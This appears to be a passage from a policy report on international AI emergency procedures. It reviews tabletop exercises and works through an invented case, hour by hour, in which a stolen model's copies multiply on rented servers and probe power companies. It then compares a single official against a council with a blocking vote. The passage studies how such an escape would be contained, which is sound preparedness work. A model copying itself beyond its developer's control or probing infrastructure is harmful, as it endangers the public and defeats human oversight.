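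Participants in American exercises also favoured preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, fast technical analysis and more resilient infrastructure. According to RAND, the players acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more sessions, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The agreement on planning is encouraging, but people who attend planning exercises usually conclude that planning is useful.

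Exercises between governments have revealed less. In June 2024 an American cybersecurity agency held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts from companies, the US government and foreign governments, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The agency did not disclose the scenario. On 18 May 2026 the G7's finance ministries, central banks and regulators rehearsed a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once. The US Treasury (2026) called the exercise a success but gave no findings.

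Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October that the G7 would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The official communiqué mentioned only a discussion of frontier AI and ways to strengthen collective preparedness, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. Officials had not announced a date for the exercises when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared. There appears to be no public record of governments rehearsing the decision to declare an international AI emergency.

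AI companies rehearse too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios. It also found that the industry's planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of the US Congress. That may shape later laws, but it won't help a duty officer in another country during the first night.

### How much an exercise can prove

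This evidence is weak because organisers choose the scenario and often judge their own success, while players know their decisions carry no risk of deaths, lawsuits or electoral defeat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years, an unusually large number, but its findings rest on the experience of the people who ran the games. Columbia University's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* summarises research in which exercises helped participants understand their roles and repeatedly exposed unclear leadership and poor communication about risks. The researchers wanted exercises to be evaluated rigorously, with reliable measures of performance. For an AI body, these could include how many minutes a deputy takes to answer and the share of governments that acknowledge a warning within an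 hour.

A few successful exercises are also weak evidence that a procedure works. Suppose a procedure would fail in one emergency out of five, and that exercises are perfectly realistic. Three exercises in a row would still succeed 51% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require 14 exercises, which would take at least 39 years at ConvEx-3's pace. An AI body therefore needs frequent small drills, such as an unannounced call every month, as well as an occasional large exercise.

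Failures in a rehearsal are more informative than successes, because officials who can't agree on a threshold when nothing is at stake probably won't agree on one in a real emergency. Some organisers also deliberately make the evidence unclear, which is closer to how a real AI emergency might begin. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

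### A stolen model, hour by hour

The company, numbers and rules in this case are invented. Larkfield, an American developer, has a model that can break into power companies' networks, and customers can reach it only through Larkfield's own service. Every government involved has joined the procedure. Its rules, much stricter than current law, require Larkfield to call its government and the international body within an hour of discovering a theft.

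Gomez and Machado argue that triggers work in practice only if it is clear who can see what data at each point. The table shows this for Larkfield's case, using the timetable proposed earlier for different audiences. The duty officer sends these warnings regardless of who takes the main decision.

| Time | What is known | Who is told | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Someone copied the weights nine days ago; copies are running on rented servers in Brazil and Poland | The duty officer and the US government | Nothing |
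| Hour 2 | Another copy is running in Malaysia; the copies are probing power companies | The three host governments, other developers and power companies | Nothing |
| Hour 6 | The copies are multiplying; experts think there are between 5 and 200 | All governments; hosts and developers also learn the model's name | What is happening, that households need do nothing, and when the next notice is due |
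| Hour 12 | An intruder is in a Polish power company's office network, but the power is still on | All governments get technical signs to look for | The intrusion and the range of estimates |
| Hour 24 | The thief used a flaw in a file-transfer program; one suspected server held a harmless model | All governments and power companies learn the model's name; a few technical teams get the flaw | A correction about the harmless server |
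| Hour 72 | No new copy has appeared for two days, but the thief may have one offline | No new restricted warning | The developer's name; the technical signs came out at hour 48 |
| Day 30 | No copy has run since the first day; the weights are still missing | All governments | The end of the emergency and a preliminary review |

To compare the two designs, assume that two copies are running in Brazil, one in Poland and one in Malaysia at hour 0, though nobody yet knows how many there are. The number in each country doubles every six hours until that country's cloud companies cut off the servers, and no copy moves abroad.

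**One official advised by experts.** At hour 0 the duty officer escalates the case under the rule for stolen weights. At hour 2 the official begins consulting Larkfield and the US government, and the rules allow two hours for this. American investigators ask for a day's delay to watch the thief. The request has some merit, but the copies are multiplying, so the official offers the investigators the servers' records instead. At hour 4 the official declares an emergency, publishes a page of reasons and asks the host governments to cut off the servers.

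Brazil and Poland do so by hour 6, shutting down six copies. Ten experts join a call, write down their estimates before talking, and decide from scratch whether there is an emergency. Eight think there is, and the body publishes the count and the other two's arguments. At hour 12, after the intrusion in Poland, the official asks Malaysia again. The declaration is only advisory, and the one Malaysian minister who can sign the order is travelling and has named no deputy. Malaysia cuts off the last 16 copies at hour 24, and the Polish authorities reconnect the harmless server.

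At hour 72 the official keeps the emergency in force because the thief might start another copy. On day 30 the official lets the recommendations expire. The missing weights remain dangerous, so standing advice to power companies replaces the emergency measures.

**A council with a blocking vote.** The duty officer escalates at hour 0 as before, and at hour 2 technical staff begin drafting an order that would bind every host country for 30 days. They send it to the council's 41 members at hour 6. The order takes effect at hour 18 unless 31 members vote to stop it, and the United States can't vote because Larkfield is American. By hour 12, 14 members have voted to stop the order, mostly out of concern for other services on the same machines. Nine support it and 17 have not answered.

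At hour 18 the order stands because 19 votes to stop it are too few. All three countries cut off their servers, which by then are running 32 copies. At hour 24 staff exempt the harmless server under the order's clause on mistakes. At hour 72 the council reviews the evidence, and nobody proposes lifting the order early. The order expires on day 30 because staff don't ask for a renewal, and the same standing advice follows.

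| | One official | Council with a blocking vote |
|---|---|---|
| Decision takes effect | Hour 4 | Hour 18 |
| Last copies cut off | Hour 24 | Hour 18 |
| Copies cut off in total | 22 | 32 |
| People who see the secret evidence | 20 | 102 |
| Chance of a leak within a week | 18% | 64% |
| Who answers for the result | The official for the declaration, Malaysia for its delay | Members that voted; silent members hardly at all |

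The official acts 14 hours earlier, but the last copies run for six hours longer. On these figures, the official's design lets fewer copies run than the council's only if Malaysia acts within about 28 hours. Real copies would probably move to whichever country was slowest, which strengthens the case for a binding order. Using both designs would be better still. If the official had declared at hour 4 and the council's order had reached Malaysia at hour 18, the total would have been 14 copies.

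The leak figures use the earlier assumption that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in the first week. Under the first design, the official, ten experts and nine staff see the evidence. The council adds two people from each of 41 governments. Giving members only a summary would reduce the risk, but they would then vote on evidence they couldn't check.

The council's members are less accountable than its published votes suggest. Twelve members never answered, and if all twelve had voted to stop the order, the votes against it would have reached exactly the 31 needed. Their silence let the order stand, yet none of them had to defend a position. The council could fix this by publishing the names of silent members and requiring each to explain its silence within a week.

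The council's delay is useful if the alarm is false. Suppose Larkfield discovers at hour 9 that a contractor had put test copies on the servers by mistake. Under the first design, Brazilian and Polish customers have by then been without service for three hours. Under the second, staff withdraw the order before it takes effect and nobody loses service, although the public has received a needless warning.

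Neither design shortens the nine days in which nobody noticed the theft. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency channels across the whole AI supply chain, including energy and telecommunications companies. With such a channel, a cloud company that noticed a strange transfer could have called Larkfield a week earlier. The Malaysian delay would have been easier to prevent, since a single unannounced call would have shown that the minister had no deputy.

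### Signs that the procedure is failing

Most of these failures show up in small ways before they do much damage. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which participants in several countries and time zones struggled to synchronise their responses. An observer said that government ministries "don't always align their communication". This is an embarrassment in an exercise, but in Larkfield's case two governments might publish different figures for the number of copies on the same evening.

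Somebody outside the chain of command should watch for these signs during drills and minor incidents, because the people running an emergency will be too busy. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a well-run body will raise many false alarms, so their number alone is weak evidence of failure. A bigger worry is governments responding more slowly to each new warning.

| Failure | How it shows early | First remedy |
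|---|---|---|
| Late declaration | Calls open with a debate about whether the event qualifies; officials wait for proof of harm | Add the disputed kind of event to the list of triggers |
| Repeated false alarms | Governments take longer to acknowledge each warning, or stop acting on it | Publish what went wrong; use milder measures while staff check |
| Deadlock | Members keep asking for evidence without saying what would change their vote; staff stop proposing measures they expect to lose | Set a time after which the measure takes effect unless members stop it |
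| Capture by a state or company | Warnings about one country's developers take longer than others; drafts soften after unrecorded calls | Log every contact; let the independent reviewer compare drafts |
| Leaks | Journalists ask about facts in restricted messages; shares move before a notice; attackers change tactics soon after a private warning | Send fewer people the full details; bring forward the public notice |
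| Conflicting announcements | Governments give different figures for the same hour, or learn of each other's measures from the news | Issue one numbered text with a time on it; track every government's advice |
| Measures that never end | Renewals repeat the previous reasons; nobody can name the condition for lifting the measure | Require new evidence and a larger majority for each renewal |
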